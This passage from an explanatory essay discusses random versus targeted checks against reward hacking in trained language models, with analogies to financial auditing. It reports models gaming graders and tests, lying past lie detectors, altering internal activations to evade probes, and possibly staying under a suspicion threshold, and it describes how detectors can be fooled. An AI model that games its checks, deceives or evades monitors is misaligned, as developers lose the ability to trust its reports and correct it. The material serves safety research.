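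When L is large, the formula treats a rare heavy penalty as about equal to a frequent light one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* on a chat model trained to maximize a reward model's score. They randomly checked 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, replacing the original score with one from better reward models and penalizing answers that the original had overrated. They adjusted the penalty so that its expected size was the same at each rate.

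Frequent light penalties worked better than rare heavy ones. Other AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time with a check rate of 20%, 67.2% with a rate of 2%, and 66.6% with no checks. When penalties were rare and heavy, a handful of penalized answers dominated each training update.

In that experiment, checking suspicious answers worked about as well per check as checking random ones, unlike in the programming tests. An answer counted as suspicious when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues found slightly more answers than expected just below that threshold, which could mean the model was learning to stay under it. The excess was small enough to be chance, but it is a reason to keep some random checks.

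### When penalties teach concealment

The formula uses an average detection rate, but training can shift towards the kinds of tampering that the checks miss. Suppose an agent tampers 100 times. In 80 cases the tampering is obvious, and the detector catches 75 of them. In the other 20 the agent adds a plausible explanation, and the detector catches 2. The overall detection rate is 77%, above the 14% break-even rate. But the detector catches only 10% of the disguised cases, which is below break-even, so disguised tampering still raises the agent's expected reward and can become more common.

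Cundy and Gleave (2025) observed something similar in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, where they trained models with scores based on 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. On average, lying scores higher than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But models trained by reinforcement learning learned which lies would get past the detector, and they lied more than 85% of the time even when it had caught well over half of the lies in the original data.

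Some results from the same experiments are evidence against the worry. When the detector caught 95% of the lies in the data, the trained model lied only 8% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped, as did training it on a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% and extra monitoring that is not used in training.

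Results from 2026 are also mixed. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model for answers that a probe flagged, the model first cheated in ways the probe already missed. Later, its internal calculations changed so that the probe's scores fell, even though the researchers had only adjusted its reward. This change didn't occur when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, but the model still cheated in ways the probe missed.

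They also tested artificial detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time but made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. A reliable test applied to a random sample has the same advantage.

Wong and colleagues got more hopeful results on two other tasks, using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for penalties and easier questions. The model's rate of agreeing with patients' wrong guesses about their illnesses fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. Invented details in biographies fell by 86 points. The experiments of Li and colleagues are stronger evidence that penalties can remove cheating rather than hide it, because their check was the real test suite, whose results don't depend on the model's explanations.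 On new problems, the model cheated in at most 0.3% of answers, down from 15% before the checks began. But both groups used small models, and the training with checks lasted only 40 steps.

The effect of light, accidental pressure on large models is less clear. OpenAI found that some of its scoring models had seen the reasoning of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in about 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't made the reasoning much less revealing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls the evidence moderately strong but notes that OpenAI's measurements could have missed a rare, important change, such as a model no longer mentioning a dangerous goal that it used to mention once in a thousand affected episodes.

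Rewarding openness without using a detector might avoid the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to write reasoning that carries information about their eventual answers. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the models have no particular monitor to evade.

### Where the comparison with auditing holds and fails

Developers have several advantages over auditors. They own the environment, so they can inspect it without permission, whereas a bank can refuse an auditor by citing secrecy laws. Auditors can't rerun a financial year, but developers can run the refund task a hundred times from the same starting point and change one thing, such as removing the visible test, to see what the agent does. Developers can also use a probe to examine the model's internal calculations, though the probe is less trustworthy once training has used it as a target.

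Developers also have more control than auditors over what the party being checked learns about the check. Wasendorf could study the confirmation procedure for years and prepare for it. A model learns about a check only if the check affects its training or appears in something it reads, and a careful developer can prevent both.

Training tries far more strategies than any fraudster does. A manager who forges a bank letter usually has one plan and may go to prison if it fails. If a loophole turns up by chance once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of a million episodes will hit it about ten times. Developers should assume that training will eventually find any available way to get a high score.

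A manager may decide against fraud after reading about someone else's prison sentence, but in reinforcement learning, a fine changes the model only when an episode receives it. This helps explain why rare, heavy fines did so little.

Many of the warning signs auditors look for depend on intent, such as a manager who has debts, has a bonus at stake or habitually avoids questions. The agent that handled only order 1001 may not have planned to deceive anyone, and its summary was accurate. Asking about its motives could turn up nothing, but testing another order would expose the problem at once.

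The largest difference is that an auditor can usually find somebody who already has the answer, such as a bank with its own ledger. The payment processor's records come close to that for the refund bug, but there is no comparable record of whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is sound. For that kind of work, even if a developer keeps the model from tampering with the grader, the training signal is still a fallible opinion.
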